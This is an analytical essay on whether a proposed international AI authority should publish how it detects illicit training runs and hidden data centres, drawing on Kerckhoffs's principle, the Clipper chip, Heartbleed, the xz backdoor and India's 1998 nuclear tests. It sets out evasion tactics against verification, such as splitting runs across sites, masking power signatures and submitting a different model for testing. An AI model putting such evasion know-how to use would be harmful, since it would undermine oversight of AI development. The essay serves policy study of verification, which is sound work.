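# Should a World AI Authority Publish How It Detects Violations? Kerckhoffs's Principle and Security Through Obscurity

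## What a world AI authority would look for, and what it could publish

A world AI authority would be an international body with the power to enforce limits on how states and companies develop and use artificial intelligence. No such body exists. The case for one starts from the temptation to cheat, since a state that secretly kept building stronger systems while its rivals held back might gain a great deal. The authority would therefore need ways to detect violations, and it would have to decide how much to publish about its methods. Publishing them would let outsiders look for faults, but it could also help states evade detection. As a compromise, the authority could publish the methods and keep secret only the choices it makes in using them, such as which site its inspectors will visit next.

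By the end of November 2026, states had agreed to far less. President Trump and President Xi agreed in Shenzhen that month that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. A channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Washington's current name for AI. Britain wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a compact in 2027 with independent verification among its principles, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace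 human control, calls for global action*. But Washington planned to press the G20 not to set up any new AI oversight bodies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*.

### The violations and the assumed opponent

The authority would look mainly for training runs above an agreed limit, undeclared data centres and forbidden uses of AI. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and an agreement could cap the number of operations in it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use such a cap as one of their test cases in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but acknowledge that size is only a rough proxy for danger. Without a cap, a large run would probably take place in a few big facilities. To evade one, a violator could split the run across many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, so the authority could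 not safely ignore smaller sites.

An undeclared data centre is one that its owner leaves off the list it gives the authority. Its chips may have come from a smuggler or from a declared site, which would then have fewer chips than it reported. Forbidden uses of finished models are very hard for an outsider to detect, because the same chips can serve permitted and forbidden requests and the authority would have to know about every running copy of a model. A state could also cheat on the tests by submitting a different model from the one it runs.

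Scher and Thiergart, who wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in California, suggest reading it as an answer to how the United States and China would check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. They assume the violator is one of the most capable states, which holds the chips itself and may spend "potentially billions of dollars to subvert verification mechanisms". The billions are a planning assumption, not an estimate of what any state has spent. They want verification and enforcement to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long, though they think weaker measures still have some use in combination. An authority would also face companies and smugglers with much smaller budgets, and a secret that a large intelligence service could uncover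 might stay hidden from them for years. But a method that catches only these weaker violators would miss violations by the states with the most chips.

### Six families of detection methods

The available methods fall into six families, and a working regime would probably combine most of them.

- National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and signals intelligence, which needs no consent from the state under watch. A search for hidden data centres could also draw on analysis of power grids, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would find much unless the sites in question held something like 50,000 AI chips or more.
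- On-site inspection sends people into declared data centres to count chips, set up cameras and check that nothing has left.
- Chip tracking follows each chip from the factory to the building where it runs, with a registry of owners and locations. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so new chips are much easier to follow than the millions already in use.
- Checks built into chips make the hardware itself report on something the agreement covers, such as the chip's location.
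- Workload classification infers what kind of computation chips are running from outside measurements such as power use or network traffic.
- Human sources are whistleblowers, staff who agree to interviews, and agents whom intelligence services recruit.

A location check is an example of the built-in kind. Servers at known places around the world send a query to the chip and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far the chip can be from the server, and checks from several servers narrow down its position. The chip signs its reply with a private cryptographic key that only it holds, so no other device can answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart judged in late 2024 that chips secure enough for this were at least two years away, whereas inspectors could start counting immediately if governments let them in.

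The families also depend on one another. To show that a country has not carried out a forbidden training run, the authority would first need to locate nearly all the country's AI chips through inspection and tracking. Each data centre would then keep a log of what its chips had done. The authority would test that log by classifying workloads or by rerunning some of the logged computations in a facility that both sides trust. If the log passes, the authority would check that the chip-hours still unaccounted for are too few for a violation. A weakness in any one method leaves more chip-hours unexplained, so what a violator learns about one method can affect the whole calculation.

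### What there is to publish, and to whom

"Publishing the methods" covers several different disclosures, which an example helps to separate. Suppose a data centre has declared 10,000 AI chips. Inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random from the registry and ask to see those chips.

The rule is that declared chips stay where their owner declared them. States cannot keep to a limit they have not read, so any agreement would have to publish its rules, and the rest of this discussion assumes it does. The design is what the method measures, with what instrument and by what procedure. Here it consists of the registry, the random selection of chips and the physical inspection of each one selected.

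The method's sensitivity and blind spots come next. If 100 of the 10,000 chips are missing, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 20 are missing, the chance is about 46%, so a violator that takes 20 chips is more likely than not to avoid detection on a single visit. The count can never reveal a chip that nobody declared, which is a larger blind spot.

The operational choices are which site the inspectors visit, on which day, and which 300 serial numbers they ask for. The last category is the findings, such as a site being 40 chips short in March.

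The dispute is mainly over whether to publish a detection method's design, sensitivity and blind spots. Critics need this information to judge whether the method works, but it is also what a violator would most like to have. There is little dispute about keeping operational choices secret before an inspection, since a violator that knew the date and the serial numbers to be checked could put the right chips back in time. Publishing findings raises a separate dispute, chiefly about the inspected state's commercial and military secrets, although a detailed accusation can also reveal which instrument produced the evidence.

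The authority could publish a detection method's design and its sensitivity separately. It could announce that it measures the power draw of data centres but keep secret the size of the smallest training run it can recognise, or it could publish a detection rate from its own trials without saying what it had measured. A violator could use the design to work out what to disguise, and the sensitivity to work out how much it can do without a disguise. The sensitivity may be more useful to a member state deciding whether to rely on the authority, since a well-designed method may still miss most violations.

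It also matters who receives the document. The authority could release it to the public, to the member states, or only to named reviewers, who are experts bound to secrecy who examine a method and report whether it is sound. Releasing it to the member states would offer little protection against the opponent that Scher and Thiergart assume, because the state best able to evade the rules may well be a member and would get a copy. Companies and smugglers might take longer to get one. Named reviewers can look for faults without passing the design to any violator, provided that none of them leaks it, but everyone else has to trust their judgment.

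The authority might not get to decide whether to publish the methods behind national technical means, such as satellites and intercepts. These belong to the states that operate them, which can share a conclusion without revealing the method to the authority or the public.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers debated what to keep secret and what to reveal long before anyone thought of policing AI. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages armies needed to protect, and their large codebooks could be captured on the battlefield. Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher, including that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that no harm follows if the enemy obtains it, and that correspondents must be able to change the key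 whenever they like. The requirement about secrecy is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. It is usually taken to mean that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, shortened it to "the enemy knows the system" in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949).

Security engineers have taken this literally. In 2009 Steven Bellovin, an American computer-security researcher, recalled a former official of the US government's National Computer Security Center telling him that the Center's standard assumption was that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin. A world AI authority could assume something similar even without espionage, because a tamper-proof module that reports on a chip would sit inside the data centre of the state it monitors.

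Suppose two people encrypt their letters by moving every character the same number of places down the alphabet. The design is that procedure, and the key is the number of places, say seven. This cipher fails Kerckhoffs's test because an enemy who knows the design has only 25 keys to try. The Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher that the US government published in 2001, also has a public design, but even its shortest key is one of 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities (roughly 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>), far too many to search. If a key leaks, the users can pick another in a fraction of a second. If they had relied on a secret design and it leaked, they would have to invent a new cipher and replace every device that used the old one. In this report, a key means the small part of a system that its users keep secret and can easily replace.

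In an inspection regime, the nearest thing to a key is the choice of which site to inspect next, on what day, and which serial numbers to check. Inspectors reveal these choices when they arrive and can make new ones for the next visit with almost no effort. Chips that report their own location contain an actual cryptographic key. Anyone who extracts it can make another device pass as the chip, so Scher and Thiergart treat protecting the key as the scheme's main security problem.

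Other secrets are not keys, because the authority can't replace them if they leak. A whistleblower's name, for example, must stay hidden. The threshold at which a power reading counts as suspicious is harder to classify. The authority can change it in a minute, but only within a narrow range, because it would get too many false alarms if the threshold were too low and miss violations if it were too high.

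How far Kerckhoffs's advice about ciphers applies to detection depends on how many of the authority's methods a violator could evade just by knowing their design. An enemy who knows the design of a good cipher but lacks the key learns almost nothing from an intercepted message. But knowing the design of an inspection may be enough to evade it. If a violator knows that inspectors check only declared chips, it can train its model on undeclared ones, and the inspectors won't catch it, whichever serial numbers they choose to check.

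Security through obscurity means relying on an opponent's ignorance of the design. The alphabet cipher, for example, protects a letter only from people who have not guessed how it works. But a design can be secret without its security depending on that secrecy. Governments often classify the ciphers they use for their own secrets, and those ciphers may be as strong as the public ones. If so, the secrecy is an extra layer, and losing it would do little harm.

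To tell whether a detection method relies on secrecy or only has it as an added protection, one can ask how much a violator's chance of escaping detection would rise if it obtained the complete manual. For the count of declared chips, and a given number of missing ones, the chance would not change, because the manual does not reveal which 300 serial numbers the inspectors will choose. But if the authority flagged any data centre whose power use rises and falls in the rhythm of a training run, a violator that knew this could flatten the rhythm by giving idle chips pointless work. The authority might keep both manuals secret, but only the power test would need secrecy in order to work.

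## The case for publishing the methods

Engineers who favour open design would want the authority to publish the manuals for both the power test and the chip count, even though the power test might then catch fewer violators. They think a test that works only while violators do not know about it will eventually stop working, and that the authority cannot choose when this happens and may not notice.

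In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a guide to protecting information on shared computers. One of its principles was that the design should not be secret, and that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. Critics could then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and skeptical users could check for themselves that it met their needs. They also thought it unrealistic to expect any widely distributed system to stay secret.

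### Why engineers distrust secret designs

Much of the case for publishing is that a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. If a violator obtained the design of a secret power sensor used in 2,000 data centres, the authority would have to invent a different sensor, persuade governments to admit it and refit 2,000 buildings. Meanwhile, the violator could evade the old sensor. The authority might also never hear of the leak. If it changes its keys every month, an unnoticed theft of a key does harm for a month at most, while an unnoticed theft of the design does harm for as long as the sensors stay in place.

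Secrets could leak from a large verification system in many ways, because the people who make, install and repair each chip, sensor and program would know part of its design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which identifies more than 20 verification mechanisms, treats secure implementation across the whole infrastructure as a major challenge.

Outsiders may also find flaws that the builders missed. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that security is a negative requirement, because designers must anticipate every possible threat to show that nobody can get round a mechanism. Members of a small team who trained together are likely to overlook the same things. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how the security profession came to invite strangers to attack its work. Companies pay "bug bounties" to people who report flaws, and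 academic conferences publish successful attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses standard ciphers through contests whose entrants must publish their designs in full. Even companies that keep the rest of a product secret often use ciphers that have survived such public testing.

Hall and colleagues at New York University stress that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes an attack on it. A state with billions to spend can hire its own experts to look for flaws, so if the authority keeps the design secret, it mostly hinders the people who would have reported flaws to it.

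Builders may work more carefully if they expect strangers to read the result, but the evidence is thin because nobody can watch the same team build the same device both in secret and in public. Publication does at least force builders to write down what they are claiming. Hall and colleagues want designers to state what a system does not protect against, precisely enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can tell whether the system covers it. For the count of declared chips, designers would state that it cannot find undeclared ones, so a member state could see that it still needed satellites or informants.

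Secrecy can also create false confidence, which is particularly dangerous in detection. A bank vault's owner learns that the lock has failed when the money is gone, but a power test that every violator has learned to evade gives the same readings as it would if there were no violators. If nobody outside the authority can examine the test, its staff may take years of clean results as proof of compliance.

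Hall and colleagues concede that secrecy can slow an attacker when engineers have already used the best available protections, because the attacker has to work out how the system functions before looking for a weakness. But they object to making secrecy the main protection. They also do not want engineers to publish every detail, and they support a staged procedure in which the finder of a flaw tells the builder privately and publishes after the builder has had time to repair it.

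That procedure suits fixable flaws. If a researcher found a mistake in the software that picks serial numbers, the authority could correct it before the researcher published. But if the researcher showed that running pointless work on otherwise idle chips could hide a training run from the power test, the authority might have no fix, and publication would mainly help violators. Supporters of open design would reply that the authority should stop relying on the test, but the authority might prefer to keep it because it still catches careless violators.

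### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, an enforcement device with a partly secret design. It wanted the people the device was meant to constrain to use it in their own telephones. The chip would encrypt calls strongly but let the police listen in with legal authorisation. NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had worked on the idea for about five years to meet the needs of law enforcement. The telephone company AT&T had already announced an encryption device without police access. Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government persuaded the company to use Clipper instead and promised to buy a large number of the new devices.

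The chip used Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and classified. Two phones agreed on a new key for every call. Each chip also had its own permanent key, split between two escrow agencies so that neither could use it alone. The police gained access in the following steps.

1. Before a call began, the chip sent a "law enforcement access field", a block of 128 bits. It contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key, together with the chip's serial number and a checksum. A checksum is a short number calculated from other data, which lets the receiver detect errors or tampering.
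2. The chip encrypted the whole block with a further key that all the chips shared.
3. Police tapping the line would decrypt the block with the shared key and read the serial number.
4. The two agencies would then supply their shares of the permanent key for that serial number, and the police could use it to recover the key for the call.

Users had a reason to leave the field out, so the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a field with a valid checksum.

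Critics asked why they should trust a cipher they could not read. NIST invited 11 outside experts to study it, provided that they obtained security clearances and published their conclusions without the details. Six declined. The other five, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), published *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* in late July, about five weeks after their first meeting. They estimated that in 36 years, trying every Skipjack key would cost as much as trying every key of DES, the existing standard cipher, cost in 1993, and they saw no significant risk of a quicker attack. They did not have time for an evaluation on the NSA's scale, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, and added some tests of their own.

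The panel also concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on its secrecy. The secrecy instead hid the NSA's design techniques from foreign governments and stopped anyone from building a device that used Skipjack and worked with genuine Clipper phones but left out a proper access field. By the panel's account, then, the system satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle in protecting callers from eavesdroppers, but relied partly on security through obscurity to enforce police access.

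Blaze tested the enforcement on a prototype computer card that the NSA gave him, with a chip that included Clipper's functions. The NSA agreed that he could publish his results. He never learned how the cipher worked or the details of the checksum. He sent altered access fields to the chip and noted which ones it accepted. It rejected fields with a single bit changed and fields left over from an earlier call. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's permanent key, so it could not check whether the police could recover the right key from the field. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, so a block of random bits would pass about once in 65,536 tries.

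With enough tries, a user could find a worthless field that the chip accepted and then hold a strongly encrypted conversation that the police could not decrypt. The search could take less than an hour, according to a NIST fact sheet that Ferguson (1994) reposted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. If it took half an hour, the same search would have taken more than three years with a 32-bit checksum. The government had classified Skipjack partly to stop people from building phones that escaped police access, but Blaze could escape that access with the government's own chip.

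The panel had judged only the cipher. It had warned that security depended on the whole system and had left the other parts to a later report. The case still shows the risk of letting reviewers approve one component when a violator can attack any of them.

NIST replied that the chip's designers had fully understood the weakness. The field had to fit into 128 bits, and the call key and serial number took up 112 of them. Industry had at first opposed any checksum, because errors on the line could make the device hard to use. NIST also argued that few callers would put up with the delay and that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would choose a simpler method, such as another encryption device. The NSA had added safeguards to the production version of the card Blaze had tested.

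If NIST's account is right, the builders already knew about the weakness and had accepted it on everyone else's behalf, and Blaze explained it to the public. The length of the checksum was already public, but few people outside the government would have known what followed from it. The episode gives only modest support to the claim that outsiders find flaws insiders overlook, and better support to the claim that outsiders should be able to judge the compromises insiders make, particularly when a legislature or a foreign government has to decide whether to rely on the device. The New York Times (1994) reported that June that Blaze said the flaw could leave Clipper no more useful to the government than encryption already on the market.

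The story ran at the top of the newspaper's front page. By late July, Vice President Al Gore had postponed even the telephone version for months of studies, according to *Clipper news* (1994). This online summary listed the NSA's loss of credibility over the flaw among several causes of the scheme's decline. Other governments had also refused to adopt it. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the end but that the scheme would have failed anyway. The government would have had to protect a growing database of keys, and buyers would have had to pay for special hardware when software could encrypt calls at almost no cost. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the system, so there was little chance to learn whether publishing the weakness led more people to evade police access.

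The cipher itself held up better. The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. A day later, after several hours' work, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported an attack in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*. It worked on a version with 16 rounds of scrambling instead of 32, and was faster than trying every key. They thought this suggested that the design might not have a large margin of safety. The attack did not work on the full cipher, so the panel's verdict stood. But the panel's report had not estimated how many rounds an attacker could already break, and outsiders began to work this out within a day of the cipher's release.

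### Publication is not review

Blaze examined Clipper because the subject interested him and his employer let him spend time on it. Another published design might attract no such reader. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that a large share of websites used to encrypt their connections. An attacker could make a server send back pieces of its memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key. The faulty code had been in use for two years, and anyone could have read it in that time. Most of the companies that depended on OpenSSL had left its upkeep to a handful of people.

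Supporters of open design know about this problem. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and the developers fix bugs promptly. They also note the argument that people who benefit from free software don't have a matching incentive to improve it.

For a world AI authority the imbalance could be worse. A violator would read a published design, because evading it might be worth billions of dollars. A university researcher might not read several hundred pages about a power sensor, and could not test the sensor without access to a data centre. If the authority only published its designs, it might give violators the details they wanted and get very little criticism in return. It would also need to pay reviewers, lend them equipment and respond to their reports.

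Heartbleed does not show that secrecy would have worked better. The same mistake could have sat in a private company's code for just as long, with fewer people able to find it. Researchers at Google and at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, discovered Heartbleed independently, and openness helps make such independent discoveries possible. Website owners could then install a corrected version and replace their keys, often within days. An authority could not repair a comparable flaw in sealed hardware across thousands of data centres nearly as fast, so it would have more reason to pay for scrutiny before installation.

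### Building the tools in the open

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) suggest building the "verification stack", meaning all the hardware and software on which a check depends, in the open and offering large bug bounties. Their paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examines which kinds of safety research states such as the United States and China could share without giving away too much. They judged verification to be one of the more suitable areas, but warned that if rivals developed the tools together, one side could hide a backdoor in them and later use it to feign compliance. If the stack were open, a saboteur would have to hide the backdoor from anyone in the world who cared to look, and the bounties would reward people for finding it.

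Paying outsiders to look for flaws could be useful even if both governments had excellent engineers on the project. An American team that found a Chinese backdoor might keep it secret and exploit it, and a Chinese team might do the same with an American one. A graduate student in Brazil would have less reason to keep quiet. But Scher and Thiergart assume that a violator might spend billions on subverting verification, and such a state could outbid any plausible bounty. It would still risk someone else finding and reporting the same flaw, and this risk grows with the number of people looking.

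Sabotage can enter open software, but openness can also help expose it, as a backdoor discovered in 2024 shows. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, and then slipped a backdoor into it. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to his test machine were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to the tool. He could do so because the code was open. But the project's ordinary checks had missed the backdoor, and it had already reached test versions of several operating systems.

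Reading published code would also not prove that the device in a data centre runs that code. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, an essay on an internet forum, treats who verifies the verifier as a real problem. It proposes having both sides audit open-source code, running several independent checks so that a cheat would have to defeat them all, and adding physical or cryptographic features that reveal tampering.

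There is some precedent for sharing security designs with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both sides gained from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Checks built into AI chips would be harder to share, because designing them could require detailed chip knowledge that a state or company wants to protect. Some proposals would avoid this by doing the check with separate equipment that works without knowledge of the chip's internal design. The authority could publish the plans for that equipment without revealing how anyone's chips are designed.

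## The case for keeping the methods secret

Intelligence services, police forces and tax inspectors rarely publish how they catch people. They would probably advise a world AI authority to keep its methods secret too, because violators would study published methods more closely than anyone else. The legal scholar Peter Swire has observed that armies take the same view of their defences. The Federal Reserve, which supervises the largest American banks, long gave a similar reason for not showing them the full models behind its stress tests.

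A violator who knows what a method measures knows what to hide. Suppose the authority searches for undeclared data centres by looking for the heat from their cooling equipment. A state that knows this can spend all its concealment budget on hiding the heat, when it might otherwise have spent the money on disguising the power lines and keeping the staff quiet.

A violator that knows a detection method's limits may not have to hide anything. Scher and Thiergart estimate that power-grid analysis reveals little about sites with fewer than about 50,000 AI chips. If the authority confirmed this, a violator could build three sites of 40,000 chips each without disguising them. The estimate is already published, and anyone who understands power grids can make another, but an outsider's estimate might be wrong by a factor of two. Relying on one would be a real risk, which official confirmation would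 remove.

### Violations that cannot be undone

Software makers can risk publishing their code partly because they can learn from failures such as Heartbleed. An AI authority might not be able to correct its mistakes in time. Once a violator has trained a forbidden model, it can copy the file to as many machines as it likes, and discovering the training run a year later would not recover the copies. The authority might also never discover the run, and so never learn from its failure.

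A change in the chance of catching each violator can cause a larger change in the chance of catching them all. Suppose five violators each try once to train a forbidden model, and the authority has a 90% chance of catching each of them. The chance that it catches all five is about 59%. If publishing its methods cut the chance of catching each violator to 80%, the chance of catching all five would fall to about 33%. But if outside reviewers found flaws and fixing them raised the chance for each violator to 95%, the chance of catching all five would rise to about 77%.

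The argument from irreversible failure makes any change in the detection rate matter more, whether publication raises the rate or lowers it, so it does not favour secrecy by itself. Defenders of secrecy need to add that publication would probably lower the rate at first, since violators can exploit a weakness as soon as they read about it, while the authority needs time to fix it. The argument is also weaker for small violations, because the authority could still shut down an undeclared site with a few hundred chips and punish the owner.

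If a detection method leaked, fixing the damage could take years, whether the method relied on satellites or on sensors sealed inside data centres. The Week's *How India outwitted US spy satellites* (1998) reported that keeping American spy satellites fixed on one target around the clock required decisions by policymakers and millions of dollars a day. Moving a satellite also does not improve its camera. Supporters of open design would avoid depending on a secret this hard to replace, while intelligence officers would guard it especially well. They agree on how much damage a leak would do, but not on whether the authority could prevent one.

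### Making a violator guard against everything

A violator that does not know which methods the authority uses has to prepare for all of them or guess. Suppose the authority has six methods, uses three of them in a particular country, and catches any violator that fails to defeat all three. A violator that can afford to defeat only three methods will escape if it knows which three are in use. If it has to guess, its chance of escape is 5%, because only one of the 20 possible sets of three is right. With a larger budget it could defeat all six, but that might cost twice as much, and some violators would give up.

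This works only if violators know they have something to fear. A method that nobody suspects may catch violators, but it does not deter them, and an authority has to deter violators to prevent forbidden training runs. It would therefore have to tell states that it had several methods without saying exactly which. The calculation also assumes that each method needs its own countermeasure. In practice a single precaution, such as telling very few people about the project, can both defeat informants and make intercepted messages less useful.

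### Pokhran, 1995 and 1998

The usual example of a government harmed by revealing its methods is the United States, which failed to foresee India's nuclear tests of 1998. India had exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974 at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and did not test again for 24 years. In late 1995 American satellites recorded new activity at the site. Burr (2013), who edited declassified records of the episode for the National Security Archive at George Washington University, describes analysts struggling to interpret pictures that one of them called "clear as mud". They could see trucks, people, what might have been a satellite television dish, and cables that could connect instruments to a bomb and seemed to change shape from day to day. They could not tell whether Prime Minister Narasimha Rao had approved a test.

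By 10 December the State Department was worried enough to protest. Frank Wisner, the US ambassador, returned to New Delhi to see A.N. Varma, the prime minister's principal secretary. The Indian news site Rediff reports that Strobe Talbott, then US deputy secretary of state, later said Wisner had permission to show Varma one of the satellite photographs. According to an extract from Vinay Sitapati's biography of Rao on Scroll.in, Varma asked to keep the photographs to show to scientists, and Wisner refused. The New York Times reported the preparations on 15 December. President Clinton telephoned Rao, and India did not test.

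American intelligence reportedly saw more activity at Pokhran in the spring of 1996, and Washington again urged India to hold back. That May, Atal Bihari Vajpayee became prime minister. His Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) wanted India to have nuclear weapons openly. He ordered a test but withdrew the order before his government fell, after less than two weeks in office. *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) reports that by then the scientists had placed at least one nuclear explosive in a shaft without the Americans noticing.

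Vajpayee returned to office as India's prime minister in March 1998 and decided on 8 April to test nuclear weapons. Indian officials assured their American counterparts that they would review the country's defence policy before doing anything. They kept the plan within a small circle, and the work at Pokhran was timed and disguised to avoid detection by satellites. India exploded three devices on 11 May and announced two more tests on 13 May. *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (Gertz, 1998) quotes an official close to the CIA: "We had zero warning." Seismic stations detected the blasts of 11 May, too late for anyone to prevent them, and Pakistan carried out its own tests on 28 May. The US Senate was considering a treaty banning nuclear tests, and Gertz reported that the surprise had added to officials' doubts about whether they could catch cheating.

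George Tenet, the director of the CIA, gave a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, ten days to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report remained classified, but he described his conclusions to reporters on 2 June. He said officials and analysts had assumed that the BJP would treat its election promise as lightly as Western politicians might, and that the agencies were collecting far more pictures than their staff could study. He recommended that they bring in outside experts to challenge their assumptions, train analysts better, coordinate the agencies' collection and make clear who was in charge. He told a reporter that American failure and Indian success had contributed about equally to the surprise.

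### What the photograph taught India

Many accounts blame the surprise on Wisner's photograph. Clark (2021) argues in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* that it gave the Indian government an excellent understanding of the signs American analysts looked for, and that India then prepared its tests without showing any of them. Two weeks after the tests, the New York Times ran the headline "U.S. May Have Helped India Hide Its Nuclear Activity".

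People closer to the investigation were more cautious. In *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, Best (1998) wrote only that the protest "may have provided" some insight into American methods. Jeremiah said India had taken pains to avoid doing anything that it might have learned was useful to American analysts. When asked whether confronting India had helped it hide, he said, "we probably did suffer a little bit". Clark also repeats a story that India used a decoy elsewhere in the country to draw the satellites away, but Jeremiah gave it little credence.

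India already knew a good deal about satellites. The United States had used them to watch nuclear test sites since the 1960s, according to Gupta and Pabian's *Commercial Satellite Imagery and the CTBT Verification Process*. U.R. Rao, a member of India's Space Commission, told The Week that anyone could calculate when a satellite would pass over a region, and India had imaging satellites of its own. In 1997 Gupta and Pabian published a study of Pokhran, *Investigating the allegations of Indian nuclear test preparations in the Rajasthan desert*, based on commercial satellite images, news reports and scientific articles. But the photograph might have shown India exactly which details alarmed the CIA's analysts, which none of this would have done.

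India would have learned less from the American satellite photograph of its 1995 nuclear test preparations if Prime Minister Narasimha Rao had wanted the Americans to see them. The journalist Shekhar Gupta suggests this in ThePrint's *Why Narasimha Rao decided not to conduct tests in 1995*, reasoning that scientists who knew how to hide from satellites also knew how to be seen by them. Sitapati lists this as one of three theories that fit the known facts. It is speculation, but it shows how hard it is to tell from a single photograph which side was learning from the other.

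In 1998 few people were looking at Pokhran in any case. The agencies monitored the site regularly but not constantly, according to Best, and Jeremiah said that only one analyst was regularly assigned to study it. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told Diamond, in *India able to evade satellites*, that the agencies collected many more images than they examined promptly. Geospatial World's *Pokharan ’98* reported that a satellite photographed the preparations about six hours before the tests, while the analysts responsible were asleep. Jeremiah later put ten analysts on the material for about five days, and they could piece together signs that something was going on. Even with hindsight, they would have found nothing if India had hidden everything.

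Analysts also did not expect a test. On 13 April 1998 a CIA paper suggested that a change in India's nuclear policy was not imminent. India had also surprised Washington in 1974, 21 years before Wisner's disclosure, and Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, found the official explanations of the two failures strikingly similar. The officials whom Fair interviewed in 1999 had been confident that India would not test, partly because American pressure had apparently worked in 1995. If so, the 1995 confrontation hurt the United States by persuading Americans that India would back down, regardless of what it revealed about satellites. Fair adds that Pokhran had been so busy for so long that a little more movement was hard to notice.

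The photograph was probably a minor cause of the surprise. The other causes might have been enough without it, and the Americans spotted activity again in the spring of 1996, only months after Wisner's visit, although they missed the explosive in the shaft. The episode better supports the conclusion that showing a suspect the evidence can reveal which signs to avoid next time. Publishing a general account of how satellites work would reveal much less.

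Washington may also have gained time by using the photograph. Jeremiah thought that the United States had probably averted tests in 1995 and 1996, but he doubted that a warning in 1998 would have stopped India. Several officials told Fair that their government had too little influence over India to prevent the tests. If the confrontation did delay the tests, it did so by almost two and a half years. An authority that never showed its evidence could not delay a violation in this way.

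The episode also counts against the argument that uncertainty makes violators give up. India guarded against satellites, intercepted messages and informants all at once, and succeeded. A large training run would probably be harder to hide, because it needs tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and many suppliers. But a state that wants a forbidden model badly enough may take every precaution anyway.

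### Exemption 7(E)

American law gives some weight to the case for secrecy. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but Exemption 7(E) lets agencies withhold records compiled for law enforcement that "would disclose techniques and procedures for law enforcement investigations or prosecutions". Agencies can also withhold guidelines for such work if releasing them "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law".

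In 2010 the federal appeals court in New York held that this condition about evading the law applies only to guidelines, so an agency can withhold a technique without showing that anyone would use it to evade the law. The appeals court in Washington applies the condition to techniques as well, but it requires only a logical explanation of how release might create that risk. Congress separately allowed the Internal Revenue Service to withhold the standards it uses to choose tax returns for audit if it decides that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

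These protections have limits, several of which an AI authority could copy. Courts have generally refused to let agencies hide a technique that the public already knows about. In 1995, a federal appeals court in California did not let the FBI use the exemption to hide that its agents had made a phone call under a pretext. Agencies can sometimes still withhold the details of how they use a familiar technique, but they must release any parts of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret ones. Since 2016, they can withhold a record under most exemptions only if they foresee actual harm from releasing it. If the person who asked for the record sues, the agency must justify withholding it to a judge, who may read the documents in private.

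Under similar rules, the authority could not classify everything it does on security grounds. It would have to say what harm each disclosure might cause, and someone outside the authority could check its reasons. But the exemption is poor evidence that secrecy works, because Congress assumed when writing it that some lawbreakers would exploit what they read. The exemption also deals mostly with people who might learn about police methods from a released document, while a state with an intelligence service has other ways to find out.

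### When the secret is gone

A secret method could become known even without spying, because the authority would have to show some of its evidence whenever it accused a state and wanted the others to believe it. Wisner took his photographs away with him, but Varma had already seen them. Each accusation could likewise reveal more about how the authority detects violations. If it kept quiet to protect the method, it would know about a violation but be unable to get other governments to act on it.

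A leak would do much less damage to an authority that had planned from the start for violators who knew its methods. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how soon violators would learn the methods and how many would still catch them afterwards.

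## The middle position: publish the method, hide the draw

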